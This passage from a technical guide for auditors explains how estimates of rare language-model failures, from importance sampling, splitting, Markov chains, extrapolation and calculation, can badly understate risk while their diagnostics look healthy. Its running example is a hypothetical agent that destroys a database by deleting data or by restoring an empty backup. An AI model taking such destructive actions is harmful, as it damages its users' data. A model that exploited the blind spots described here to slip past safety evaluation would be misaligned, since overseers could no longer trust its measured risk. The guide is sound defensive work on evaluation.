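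Path B's weight is above 1, so the proposal makes this failure less likely than the tested model does. Ten thousand direct runs would have a 1% chance of finding it, ten times the chance from the same number of draws from the proposal. Three million direct runs would have a 95% chance. Evaluators who can do direct runs should therefore do them as well, even if they can do far fewer than the billions needed to confirm 10⁻⁹.

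### Theory and experiments

A traditional method for building a proposal is to find the most likely way for the rare event to happen and concentrate on that. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, gave examples where this method provably performs badly. As the event becomes rarer, the variance can fall more slowly than it does with direct sampling, or it can rise. It can even be infinite. In all their examples, the event can happen in more than one way. Their repaired estimators give explicit weight to the less likely ways, which the usual theory ignores.

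A large variance is more dangerous when the error bar doesn't show it, and *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that this can happen. In its example, a system takes one random number from a standard normal distribution and fails if the number is above γ or below −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3. The proposal is a normal distribution centred on γ, so it covers only the upper region. As γ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially. But unless the sample size also grows exponentially, the estimate will very probably be close to the probability of the upper region alone, and the reported error will be small.

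If γ is 6 and k is 0.8, the upper region has a probability of about 10⁻⁹ and the lower region about 8 × 10⁻⁷. The proposal reaches the lower region about twice in 10²⁷ draws, so an evaluator using 10,000 draws would typically report 10⁻⁹, with a relative standard error of about 2.6%. That figure would be 800 times too low. If k were above 1, the missed region would be less likely than the upper one and the estimate would be roughly right, although its true variance would still be enormous.

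Arief's group ran an experiment in which the failure region had two dominating points, their term for the most likely failing input in each part of the region. They used the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly draws samples, picks out the ones closest to failure and refits the proposal to them. With a single normal distribution as the proposal, the method found only one of the two points. Its estimates were consistently about 50% too low, although their reported relative error was mostly below 5%. A proposal made of two normal distributions did well.

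Adding components to the proposal doesn't always help enough. In another experiment, a five-dimensional input failed if it was far enough from the origin in any direction, which happened with probability 1.18 × 10⁻⁸. Proposals with 25, 50 and 75 components all underestimated this probability, though those with more components came closer. Above 20,000 draws, the reported errors were already small, so the researchers could see the problem only because they knew the true value.

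These results are relevant to language models because Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to adapt their proposals, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026).

Engineers have measured the same error with other estimators. *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (2026) examined a method that fits a fast statistical model to a limited number of simulator runs. In one group of tests, when the model estimated every failure mode's probability to within a factor of two, the median estimate was 98.9% of the true value. When it got at least one mode wrong, always by underestimating it, the median was 67.4% and the worst estimate was 5.9%. *HOLMES* (2026), which concerns manufacturing yield, describes "false convergence", where an estimate stops changing although it is wrong. One method's stability measure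 settled while the estimate had a relative error of 99.9%.

### What a guarantee requires

Arief's group also developed a method with a guarantee against this kind of underestimate. It depends on an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if an input fails, every input at least as extreme in every coordinate also fails. A single safe sample therefore shows that every input in the box between it and the origin is safe too.

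The first stage collects samples by any available method, rules out failure in every box it can, and treats everything else as a possible failure. A neural network then gives this enlarged failure region a simpler boundary that still contains all of it. The second stage finds every dominating point of the enlarged region and samples from a proposal that covers them all. The estimate is on average at or above the true probability, and with enough draws it is unlikely to fall well below it. In a simulation of one car following another, the researchers needed about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds to check whether the crash probability was below 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.7 months for direct sampling.

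The guarantee also requires a known input distribution whose extreme values are rare enough (a light tail), and formulas for finding the dominating points. The researchers point out that it doesn't apply directly to problems that aren't monotone. Failures in text aren't monotone, since adding a sentence to a harmful answer can make it harmless, and nobody has an ordering of texts in which everything beyond a failing text also fails. The researchers suggest learning a mapping to a space where the assumption would hold, but leave this to future work. If an evaluator describes a language model's failure probability as certified, the auditor should ask how they established each assumption.

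### How an altered model comes to miss failures

When the proposal is an altered copy of a language model, the training signal strongly affects which failures it can find. Yang and colleagues train their proposals with a surrogate, a score that training can increase before any failures have appeared. They want the surrogate to have high recall, meaning it scores every important kind of failure highly. Giving some harmless outputs a high score wastes some draws, but giving a kind of failure a low score can lead training to make that kind even less likely to appear.

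Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A surrogate that gives high scores to delete commands would work for that event because every such failure contains one. If the event were any destruction of the database, the same surrogate would miss path B. Yang and colleagues note that their penalty for departing from the tested model can't recover failures that the surrogate systematically misses. An auditor should therefore ask for the surrogate and try to think of failures that would get low scores from it.

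Proposals built from examples of failure have a similar weakness. Angell's group uses harmful outputs to build and tune its proposals, so the draws may miss kinds of failure that weren't in the examples.

Training can also produce good diagnostics. Yang's method adjusts the penalty's strength until the effective sample size of the observed failures is close to a chosen target. A healthy final value shows that this adjustment worked, but it is weak evidence that the proposal covers the ways of failing. The researchers warn that unseen failures can make D, the measure of uneven amplification, arbitrarily large while the effective sample size stays high.

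### A high effective sample size with 87% missing

*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) gives an extreme example of this with neural samplers, which are networks trained to draw from a target distribution when nobody has samples from it. In one test, the target had eight well-separated clusters, and Xu used a sampler that reproduced one cluster exactly and left out the other seven. It missed 87% of the target's probability, yet its effective sample size was between 97.9% and 99.6% of the number of draws. Trained samplers that reached two of the eight clusters had effective sample sizes between 90.7% and 96.5% of the number of draws, while missing 78% to 87% of the target's probability.

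Xu proves that this holds in general. If a sampler covers part of the target and its probabilities within that part are right to within a factor of e^δ, the effective sample size is at least e^(−4δ) times the number of draws. For errors of up to about 10%, that is 67% of the draws. This bound doesn't depend on how much of the target the sampler misses. A proposal that spreads its draws too widely will have a smaller effective sample size than one that reproduces a small part of the failure event perfectly.

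Xu proposes searching for the missing parts separately, because finding one point in a missed cluster is much easier than retraining the sampler to cover it. The search starts from many random points and climbs from each to a nearby peak of the target. The height and curvature of each peak give an estimate of its share of the total probability. The evaluator then counts how many of the sampler's draws fall near each peak and adds up the shortfalls.

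This method estimated the missing share to within about 0.001 on two of three test targets, with an average error of 0.018 on the third, using 2.7% of the computation needed to train the sampler. Xu also compares the peaks found by the full search with those found by a quarter as many starts, and distrusts the result if the full search found noticeably more. Of 60 test runs, 16 passed this check, and 15 of those gave estimates accurate to within 0.01. In the other run that passed, both searches had found the same four of eight clusters, and the estimate was off by 0.29.

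The method can't guarantee that nothing is missing. Xu proves that for any finite number of queries, there are two targets that look the same at every queried point, even though the sampler covers almost all of one and almost none of the other. For a cluster of 13 atoms, the search was unreliable at every temperature where the probability was split among several arrangements of the atoms.

Xu's search also needs slopes and curvatures, which text doesn't have. The closest equivalent for a language model is red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately look for failures from many starting points. Red-teaming can miss whole kinds of failure too. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular kind, 1,000 attempts have a 37% chance of missing it. A failure that is hard for red-teamers to find can still be a large part of the total probability, because how easily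 a search finds it doesn't determine how often the tested model produces it.

### Use several proposals built in different ways

An evaluator can reduce the risk by building several proposals from different surrogates, examples and, ideally, different people's ideas of how the model might fail. Retraining with the same surrogate and a new random seed is less useful, because the new proposal may miss the same failures.

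If two proposals give very different estimates, the higher one deserves more attention. By Markov's inequality, the chance that any of J unbiased estimates is c or more times the truth is at most J/c. With two proposals, there is at most a 5% chance that the higher estimate is 40 or more times the truth. If one proposal gives 10⁻⁹ and the other gives 10⁻⁶, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true probability is above 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, and so that 10⁻⁹ is too low. This assumes that the weights are correct and that the estimates exclude the judge's false positives.

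The evaluator should also combine the draws properly. Suppose a second proposal takes path B half the time and almost never takes path A. A plain average of the two estimates would usually be 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is half the true value. A better method divides each output's probability under the tested model by its average probability under all the proposals:

weight = p(y) / [(q₁(y) + … + q_J(y)) / J]

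Path A's weight is now 4 × 10⁻⁹ and path B's is 4 × 10⁻⁶. If the evaluator takes 5,000 draws from each proposal, about 2,500 will follow each path, and the estimate will be close to 1.001 × 10⁻⁶. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) found that these weights gave better results than the standard ones.

More proposals help only if they cover the regions where failures occur. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) used 108 proposals for one rare-event problem, but assumed that the user already had some idea where the rare events were.

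Having many proposals can also give a false sense of variety. Mousavi and Elvira (2026), in *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, propose a measure of how many of them really contribute something different. For J proposals, the effective number of proposals (ENP) is

ENP = 1 / (v₁²ρ₁ + … + v_J²ρ_J)

Here v is a proposal's share of the total weight. The redundancy, ρ, is the ratio of all the weight near that proposal's samples to the weight from the proposal itself. It is 1 if no other proposal samples the same region. If five proposals have equal weight and sample separate regions, each v is 0.2 and each ρ is 1, so the ENP is 5. If all five sample the same region, each ρ is 5 and the ENP is 1.

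Their experiment with a target of five clusters gave almost exactly these values. When all five proposals were centred on one cluster, the ENP was 1.0, although the effective sample size was still 73% of the number of draws. With one proposal per cluster, the ENP was 5.0 and the effective sample size was 79% of the number of draws. Six proposals in two groups of three gave an ENP of 2.0.

The ENP compares only regions that at least one proposal sampled, so a value of 5 doesn't rule out a sixth region. Because it counts proposals, it can also exceed the number of clusters they reach. In another experiment with the same target, a standard adaptive method averaged an ENP of 4.47 but reached only 3.6 of the five clusters on average. To apply the ENP to text, the evaluator also has to choose how to score the similarity of two outputs, and a poor choice could make two different kinds of failure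 look the same.

### Defensive mixtures

Another common safeguard is to take some of the draws from the tested model itself. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) credits this method, called a defensive mixture, to Hesterberg. If a is the share of draws from the tested model, the mixture is

q_mix(y) = a × p(y) + (1 − a) × q(y)

Since q_mix(y) is at least a × p(y), the weight p(y)/q_mix(y) is at most 1/a. If a is 10%, no weight exceeds 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a cap to derive guarantees for finite samples.

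For a language model, this cap holds only if the evaluator chooses between the two models once per output and lets the chosen model write the whole text. An evaluator could instead mix the two models' probabilities at every token, but then each token's ratio can be as high as 1/a, and for an output of L tokens the cap becomes

(1/a)^L

With a 10% share, that is 1,000 for three tokens and 10⁵⁰⁰ for 500 tokens. Token-by-token mixing can therefore be reported as a defensive mixture while giving almost no protection.

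Even a cap of 10 is very weak when the reported probability is 10⁻⁹. In the two-path example, a 10% share of whole outputs raises path B's probability per draw from 10⁻⁷ to

(0.1 × 10⁻⁶) + (0.9 × 10⁻⁷) = 1.9 × 10⁻⁷

Ten thousand draws would still miss path B in 99.8% of evaluations.

A 10% defensive share of 10,000 draws gives only 1,000 direct tests. If the proposal never reaches a certain kind of failure, only those tests can find it. If none of them does, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 3 × 10⁻³ on its probability. Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁹ would take three billion draws in the defensive share alone. Raising the share lowers the cap on the importance weights, but *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) notes that the estimator then becomes more like direct sampling and can lose the benefit of a good proposal.

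### Score known failures under the proposal

The auditor can calculate how likely the proposal was to produce a failure it never drew, as long as someone has found that failure by other means. The failure might come from red-teaming, a real incident, a direct run or someone else's proposal.

The auditor places each failing text after the prompt that the claim covers and computes its weight as usual. The judge must also confirm that the text counts as a failure for that prompt. A red-teamer may have used a different prompt to get the text, as long as the auditor scores it under the one the claim covers.

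It helps to compare a known failure's weight with the sum of all the failing weights in the evaluator's sample, which equals the number of draws times the estimate. If the known failure's weight is larger, drawing that failure once would have more than doubled the estimate. In the two-path example, the sum is 10,000 × 10⁻⁹, or 10⁻⁵. A red-teamer's path B failure has a weight of 10, a million times larger, so finding that one text is enough to reveal a problem that none of the diagnostics detected.

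Failures that the tested model produces normally have somewhat larger weights than failures that the proposal produces, because the proposal draws high-weight outputs too rarely. If the weights are log-normal and the variance of their logarithms is s², the typical weight is larger by a factor of e^(s²). This factor is 33 when s² is 3.5, which was the limit for trusting the error bar with 1,000 failures.

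An outsized weight also doesn't prove that the estimate is badly wrong. The known failure may be an odd text that the tested model would hardly ever write, so it adds almost nothing to the total. The auditor should score several variants of that text and check how probable that kind of failure is under the tested model. If many texts of the same kind have outsized weights, the evaluator should build a proposal that targets that kind and estimate again.

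The test is fair only if the evaluator didn't use the same failures to build the proposal, so it makes sense to keep some red-team results from the evaluator until the proposal is final. Passing shows that the proposal covers those failures, but it reveals little about kinds of failure that neither the evaluator nor the red-teamers thought of.

### Add up the failures already found

Known failures also give a lower bound that doesn't depend on any proposal. One run can't produce two different complete outputs, so the probabilities of distinct failing outputs y₁ to y_m simply add up:

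μ ≥ p(y₁) + … + p(y_m)

If a red-teamer finds one exact path B text that the tested model produces with probability 2 × 10⁻⁷, the failure probability is at least 200 times the reported 10⁻⁹, and the auditor can reject the figure without drawing any samples. If the probabilities of the failures found so far add up to only a small number, that isn't evidence for the figure, because the sum leaves out every failure that nobody has found.

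For long outputs the sum is nearly always tiny. If the average token has a probability of 0.8 (a geometric mean), a 500-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸, and millions of such answers would still add up to almost nothing. The auditor can get a more useful bound by scoring just the opening of a known failure and letting the tested model write the rest:

μ ≥ P(opening) × P(failure, given the opening)

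If a ten-token opening has a probability of 10⁻⁷ and 600 of 1,000 sampled continuations end in failure, the failure probability is at least about 6 × 10⁻⁸. This bound has some sampling error, but direct sampling can estimate it well because the continuations fail often. The auditor can add the results for several openings, as long as no opening is the beginning of another.

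## Check figures obtained by splitting, extrapolation or calculation

Evaluators sometimes estimate small failure probabilities without importance sampling. They may approach failure in stages, run a Markov chain through possible outputs, extend a trend beyond the data, or calculate the probability from the model's parameters. The limits on k-hat and the largest weight don't apply to these methods, so the auditor needs to find out which method produced the figure and check the assumption it relies on.

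### Splitting

Splitting writes a rare probability as a product of commoner ones. The evaluator chooses a progress score that rises as an output gets closer to failure, then sets a series of cut-offs, L₁, L₂ and so on, with failure itself as the last stage:

μ = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) × … × P(failure, given that the score passed every earlier cut-off)

In splitting, nine stages with a probability of one in ten each give a probability of 10⁻⁹. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) gives "subset simulation" as another name for the method and describes it as a kind of sequential Monte Carlo.

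In a typical version, the evaluator draws 1,000 outputs, called particles, and sets the first cut-off so that the 100 highest-scoring outputs pass. The program copies those 100 until there are 1,000 again. It then makes random changes to each copy and rejects any change that takes the copy back below the cut-off. This produces a fresh sample of outputs that pass the first cut-off, and the evaluator repeats the process with a higher one.

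Each stage estimates a probability of 0.1 from 1,000 particles, so its relative variance is 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. Small relative variances add up when the factors are independent, which gives

relative standard error ≈ √(9 × 0.009) ≈ 28%

Direct sampling would need about 12 billion runs for the same precision. But the 28% error is a best case, because it requires all 1,000 particles at each stage to be independent, and 900 of them started as copies. If the random changes are so slight that 1,000 particles are equivalent to only 100 independent ones, the error rises to 90%.

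In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues applied splitting to small neural networks, including one with six inputs that predicted whether two cars would collide. Earlier work using formal verification, which covers every possible input, had shown that this network could violate 172 of 500 stated properties. Splitting found violations of all 172, while ten billion direct samples per property missed the eight rarest.

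Each particle went through 1,000 random changes per stage. Because the network was small, a typical estimate took about three seconds. A language model would have to generate new text for every change, so 1,000 particles and nine stages would take about eight million outputs.

Webb's group checked splitting for bias using properties with violation probabilities above about 10⁻⁶·⁵, where direct sampling was accurate. Their program stops and reports zero once the running estimate falls below a preset threshold, which was e⁻²⁵⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹) in one experiment with an image classifier. If a splitting report gives a probability of zero, the auditor should ask what threshold the program used.

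### When the progress score ignores a kind of failure

The earlier agent can destroy a database either by running delete commands (path A, probability 10⁻⁹) or by restoring an empty backup (path B, probability 10⁻⁶). If the progress score rises as the agent's commands get closer to a deletion, a path B run scores low until it restores the backup.

The first 1,000 particles have only a 0.1% chance of including a path B failure. The first cut-off then keeps the 100 particles closest to a deletion, and all later particles descend from those. If small changes to those 100 can't lead to path B, the evaluator will almost always report about 10⁻⁹, a thousand times too low. Every stage will look normal, with about a tenth of the particles passing.

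Known failures make it easy to test the progress score. The auditor can cut off a path B failure at several points and compute the score at each. If the score stays near its minimum until the last step, splitting would probably have discarded that run early.

The auditor should also ask how many of the original particles have descendants among the final failures. If 500 failing outputs all descend from one particle, they are much weaker evidence than 500 independent failures. The auditor can gauge the effect by comparing estimates from several complete runs, each with new starting particles.

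### Weighted Ensemble sampling

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (October 2026) adapts splitting to text written token by token. The tested model starts N outputs, each with a weight of 1/N. After every few tokens, the program pauses and sorts the unfinished outputs into groups by some measure of progress. It draws about the same number of copies from each group, choosing outputs in proportion to their weights, and divides the group's total weight equally among the copies. The tested model then continues writing each copy. The estimated failure probability is the total weight of the outputs that failed.

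Because the tested model writes every token and each group keeps its total weight, the estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups. The grouping does affect the variance. For large N, each pause contributes

(1/N) × Σ (π²/a) × (U + V)

where the sum runs over the groups. Here π is the group's probability under the tested model and a is its share of the N places. V measures how much the group's members differ in their chances of eventually failing, and U measures how much those chances typically change before the next pause. Good groups therefore contain outputs that are about equally likely to end in failure. (The first stretch of text, before any grouping, adds a similar term of its own.)

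Unlike simpler splitting, this method keeps some low-scoring outputs, so it can still reach path B. Suppose there are 1,000 places in ten groups, and the lowest group holds nearly all the probability, so its 100 members each have a weight of about 0.01. About one evaluation in 10,000 will include a path B failure and give an estimate of about 0.01, while the rest will give about 10⁻⁹. The average is correct, at about 10⁻⁶, but direct sampling with 1,000 runs would be ten times as likely to find path B.

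The published tests show how much the grouping matters. In one, TinyStories-33M, a small story-writing model, continued a story about a girl who finds a huge cabinet, and a classifier scored the result for toxicity. Each method ran 40 times, with 14,336 samples per run.

| How the program grouped unfinished stories | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one run | Efficiency relative to direct sampling |
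|---|---|---|---|
| By toxicity score | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 |
| At random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |
| By the model's internal activity at first, then by toxicity score (best version shown) | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16 |

Grouping by toxicity score made the method less efficient than direct sampling, although 97% of the final outputs were failures. A half-written story may contain no sign of later toxicity, so early scores predict the final result poorly. Random grouping had the highest effective sample size in the comparison, 4,085, yet 91% of its runs gave an estimate of zero.

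Even the best version's standard deviation was 1.6 times the probability it was estimating. The formula for ideal splitting gives a relative error of about 6% for 14,336 particles and five stages, each with a probability of one in ten. The comparison value of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ is also imprecise, because it comes from 13 failures in about a million direct samples. Its 95% interval runs from 0.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, so the test can't distinguish a method with a 1% error from one with a 30% error.

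The researchers also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, where the failure probabilities in the main results were between 0.25% and 4%. With 1,024 samples, the estimates from the version that used internal activity were off by 14% to 26%. These tests support using the method for fairly common failures, but the probabilities tested are too far from 10⁻⁹ to support a figure that small.

Weighted Ensemble does have an advantage when the definition of failure changes. In another story test, the researchers lowered the toxicity cut-off from 5 to 3 and reused the old samples. Two methods with proposals built for the original cut-off gave estimates about 60% too low, while the Weighted Ensemble estimates were off by 1% to 14%. An auditor who disagrees with the evaluator's judge could therefore apply a different judge to the saved outputs, though the result may be imprecise if the new failures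 are rare.

### Splitting over prompts

Splitting can also search over prompts, so it can test a model through its public interface. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) generates prompts from lists of 200 random numbers. Each list is converted into a prompt of 40 tokens, which are supplied by a second, usually small, language model called the surrogate. Small changes to the numbers produce new prompts, and the progress score is the severity of the tested model's response.

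The researchers looked for responses of at least 20,000 tokens and for extremely repetitive text. The smallest probability they reported was 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing at least 6,000 tokens. They compared the method with direct sampling in four cases, and each time the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

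The figure depends heavily on the surrogate, because the surrogate determines which prompts are likely. For Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the probability of an overlong response was 54.5% when the model served as its own surrogate and 0.93% when Qwen3-0.6B did. Both numbers are correct, because they refer to different sets of prompts. Eshra's group warns that these probabilities do not estimate how often users will see the behavior. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts.

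Tied scores can also cause errors. The program multiplies by 10% at each cut-off, which is correct only if exactly a tenth of the particles pass. When many responses have the same length, more than a tenth may pass. If 15% pass each of eight cut-offs, the estimate will be too low by a factor of 1.5⁸, or about 26. The auditor can ask for the number that passed at each stage and redo the multiplication. Webb's program avoids this error by counting the particles that pass.

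### Markov chains over whole outputs

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, start with a complete output and change it repeatedly. At each step, their program cuts the text at a random point and lets the tested model write a new ending. If the new text has a higher score, the program keeps it. If the score is lower, the program keeps it with probability

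e^(−λ × drop in score)

and otherwise goes back to the old text. The setting λ controls how strongly the chain favors high scores. After enough steps, the chain visits each output with a frequency proportional to its probability under the tested model times e^(λ × score).

A single value of λ isn't enough, because the constant of proportionality is unknown. The researchers therefore raised λ in ten steps and combined the results with ordinary samples from the tested model. Chains with neighboring values of λ visit some of the same scores, and the program uses that overlap to work out all the constants together. The procedure doesn't need token probabilities, so an outside evaluator could use it through an interface that returns only text, if it also lets them supply the beginning of an answer.

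The researchers estimated how often TinyStories-8M, a model trained on simple children's stories, would write text with a very high reading age. Using about 400 million generated tokens, their method gave estimates orders of magnitude below what direct sampling could reach with the same number of tokens. The direct sample had about four million outputs, so it could check the estimates only down to roughly 10⁻⁶. When the researchers doubled the length of the chains, some estimates in the far tail changed by nearly 100%. They concluded that those estimates were probably of the right order of magnitude.

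The method assumes that the chains move freely among all the important kinds of failure. In the experiment, chains with a strong preference for high scores often got stuck in text that repeated a syllable such as "ru" dozens of times. Almost any new ending would have scored lower, so the program kept rejecting the changes. Early tokens are especially hard to change. In a 100-token output, only about one cut in ten falls within the first ten tokens, and such a cut discards nearly everything that made the old score high.

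The usual check for stuck chains is the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares several chains that use the same λ. For long chains it is approximately

1 + (variance of the chains' averages) / (average variance within a chain)

Dorman's group discarded results for which the statistic was 1.1 or more. This check catches chains that disagree, but if every chain has gone from ordinary text to path A, they will agree closely and the estimate will leave out path B. Starting half the chains from path B failures doesn't fix the estimate if no chain crosses between the paths. Half the sampled failures will then come from each path because of where the chains started, even if path B is a thousand times more likely. The statistic can still be close to 1 if failures on both paths have similar scores.

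An auditor should ask the evaluator to start chains from several known kinds of failure and count how often they cross from one kind to another. If the count is zero, the chains haven't measured the relative probabilities of those kinds. The evaluator should also report the overlap between neighboring values of λ (Dorman's group required at least 0.03) and compare the full estimate with one calculated from half the steps.

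Dorman and colleagues say that the chain needs a score that can rise gradually, so a yes-or-no judgment of failure won't work. For unsafe answers, they suggest counting words associated with unsafe text. Such a score doesn't guide the chain toward unsafe answers that avoid those words.

### Forecasts from the highest-risk prompts

To extrapolate, researchers measure failures where they are common enough to count and extend the trend to where they are too rare to count. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a sample of prompts to a larger set. They measure each sampled prompt's failure probability p, convert it to a score of −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest score will rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts.

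On this scale, risk can increase quickly. Suppose the highest failure probability is 10⁻⁹ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if the line continues, it will shrink by a third of its current size each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecast is therefore 10⁻⁴ for 10,000 prompts and about 1 in 460 for 100,000.

The researchers made forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they had measured. For the highest probability of one exact harmful sentence, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

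The same line can forecast the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds some threshold, and that share could be as small as 10⁻⁹. The average error of these forecasts was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of six. But the researchers had only 100,000 prompts for each harmful question, so they couldn't check shares below about 10⁻⁵. They also drew the test prompts and the forecast prompts from the same source. If users start writing different kinds of prompts after release, the line may no longer apply.

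### Forecasts from a failure-prone copy

A method from May 2026 instead extrapolates from blends of two models. The evaluator takes the tested model and a copy that refuses much less often, and blends their logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. A setting α runs from 0 (only the failure-prone copy) to 1 (only the tested model). In tests with Qwen 3 4B, once the failure rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as α increased. The evaluator can therefore measure the rate at values of α where failures are common and extend the line to α = 1.

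The developers had 100,000 direct runs for each prompt, so they could observe failure rates only down to about 10⁻⁵. Their main result was that the method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than direct sampling to separate prompts that failed at least once in those 100,000 runs from prompts that never did. This tests how well the method ranks prompts, which it could do well even if all its probabilities were a hundred times too low.

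### How a straight line goes wrong

Suppose an evaluator measures failure rates down to 10⁻³ and extends the line to 10⁻⁹, six orders of magnitude further. If the slope is wrong by 10%, the answer is off by 0.6 orders of magnitude, and

10^0.6 ≈ 4

A 10% error in the slope therefore makes the final figure too high or too low by a factor of about four, and a 50% error by a factor of 1,000.

If the true relationship is a straight line, random error in the slope can be small. Five evenly spaced points between 10⁻¹ and 10⁻³, with 100 failures each, would typically put the forecast within a factor of 1.6 of the truth. The lowest point would take 100,000 runs. But a confidence interval from that fit assumes the line stays straight for another six orders of magnitude, and none of the measured points can confirm this.

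A second way of failing can break the line without affecting the points at all. Suppose the blended model follows path A with probability 10^(−9α), while path B has a probability of 10⁻⁶ at every setting because the alteration didn't affect it:

| α | Path A | Path B | Total failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.126 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.126 |
| 0.2 | 0.0158 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0158 |
| 0.3 | 0.0020 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0020 |
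| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ |

The first three points lie almost exactly on a line that reaches 10⁻⁹ at α = 1, a thousandth of the true value. At α = 0.3, path B adds only 0.05% to the total. The evaluator would need about two billion runs of the blended model to detect this, whereas three million runs of the tested model would probably reveal path B directly.

The auditor should therefore ask for results from direct runs of the tested model as well as the fitted line. Reading failures from several values of α also helps, because a kind of failure that becomes more common relative to the others as α approaches 1 may dominate in the tested model. The evaluator can test the line by leaving out the lowest measured rates and predicting them from the rest. Accurate predictions over two orders of magnitude support extending the line modestly, but are weak evidence that it holds over the next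 six.

### Calculation without sampling

Researchers can sometimes estimate a probability from a network's parameters without running the network on any inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, ARC, 2026) does this for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of numbers and then applies a fixed function, such as replacing negative values with zero.

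The calculation starts from the distribution of the inputs, which are independent normal random numbers. It describes this distribution by its cumulants, a series of quantities that begins with the averages and covariances. Higher cumulants measure how far a distribution is from normal. The program works out how each multiplication changes the cumulants, then approximates the effect of the fixed function with the first few terms of a series. It repeats this layer by layer up to the output.

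To create rare events, the researchers made the final step indicate whether a value was above 3. They tested 205 networks with random parameters, four hidden layers and 256 units per layer. The calculation took about as much compute as 5,695 direct samples, which provide little information about probabilities below 1 in 5,695. The calculation's relative error was under 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower, about 2 × 10⁻⁶. It still did better than the other methods in the comparison down to almost 2 × 10⁻⁸.

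Those networks are very different from a language model. Their parameters were random, and the researchers have good guarantees only for untrained networks. Training gives the parameters structure that the approximation doesn't account for, and Wu and colleagues expect that handling it would require information about how training went. The method also does worse in deeper networks. For the basic task of estimating average outputs, it was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, but only 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

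The method also needs an exact formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for the prompts people send to a chatbot. Language models add another difficulty because they draw each token at random and feed it back in as input for the next.

If an evaluator reports a calculated figure for a language model, the auditor should ask for comparisons with direct sampling on the same trained model, using failures common enough to count. The auditor should also ask for evidence that the approximation error stays small as the failures become rarer. Repeating the calculation doesn't check the figure, because it gives the same answer every time, including any error from the approximation.

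## Test the estimator on events whose probability is known

Diagnostics can show signs that an estimate may be wrong. An auditor can also measure the error by asking the evaluator to run the same procedure on events whose probabilities, called reference probabilities, are already known from a separate method. If the procedure gives 10⁻¹¹ for an event with a reference probability of 10⁻⁹, its estimate is a hundred times too low, even if its effective sample size looks good.

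The test events have to be about as rare as the reported failure, because an estimator can work well at one level of rarity and fail at another. Yang and colleagues gave the Markov chain method of Dorman's group slightly more computing time than their own method. The Markov chain method estimated an event with probability 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ to within 3%, but returned zero for all three events with probabilities of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ or less. Accurate reference probabilities for such rare events are hard to get, because nobody has enough computing time to count them with a large model.

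### References from counting

In 2024 Wu and Hilton avoided this problem by using tiny models. They ran three transformers (the standard design for language models), with one, two and four layers, on eight kinds of random input. Each model received 2³², or about 4.3 billion, inputs of each kind. One kind was strings of hexadecimal characters, and another was English words in random order. Each event was the model giving one particular token the highest probability of coming next. For each model and kind of input, they picked 256 tokens at random from those for which the measured probability of this event was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

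They then tested four estimation methods, each with a budget of 65,536 runs of the model. Two were importance sampling methods that search for inputs leading to the target token:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling makes an input token more likely if it tends to raise the target's score. It treats each position separately, so it can miss combinations of tokens.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling moves through whole inputs by replacing one token at a time, so it can find combinations.

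The other two extrapolate from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and don't need to find an input that triggers the event:

- Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits each recorded activity pattern into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones.
- Gaussian Logit Difference fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

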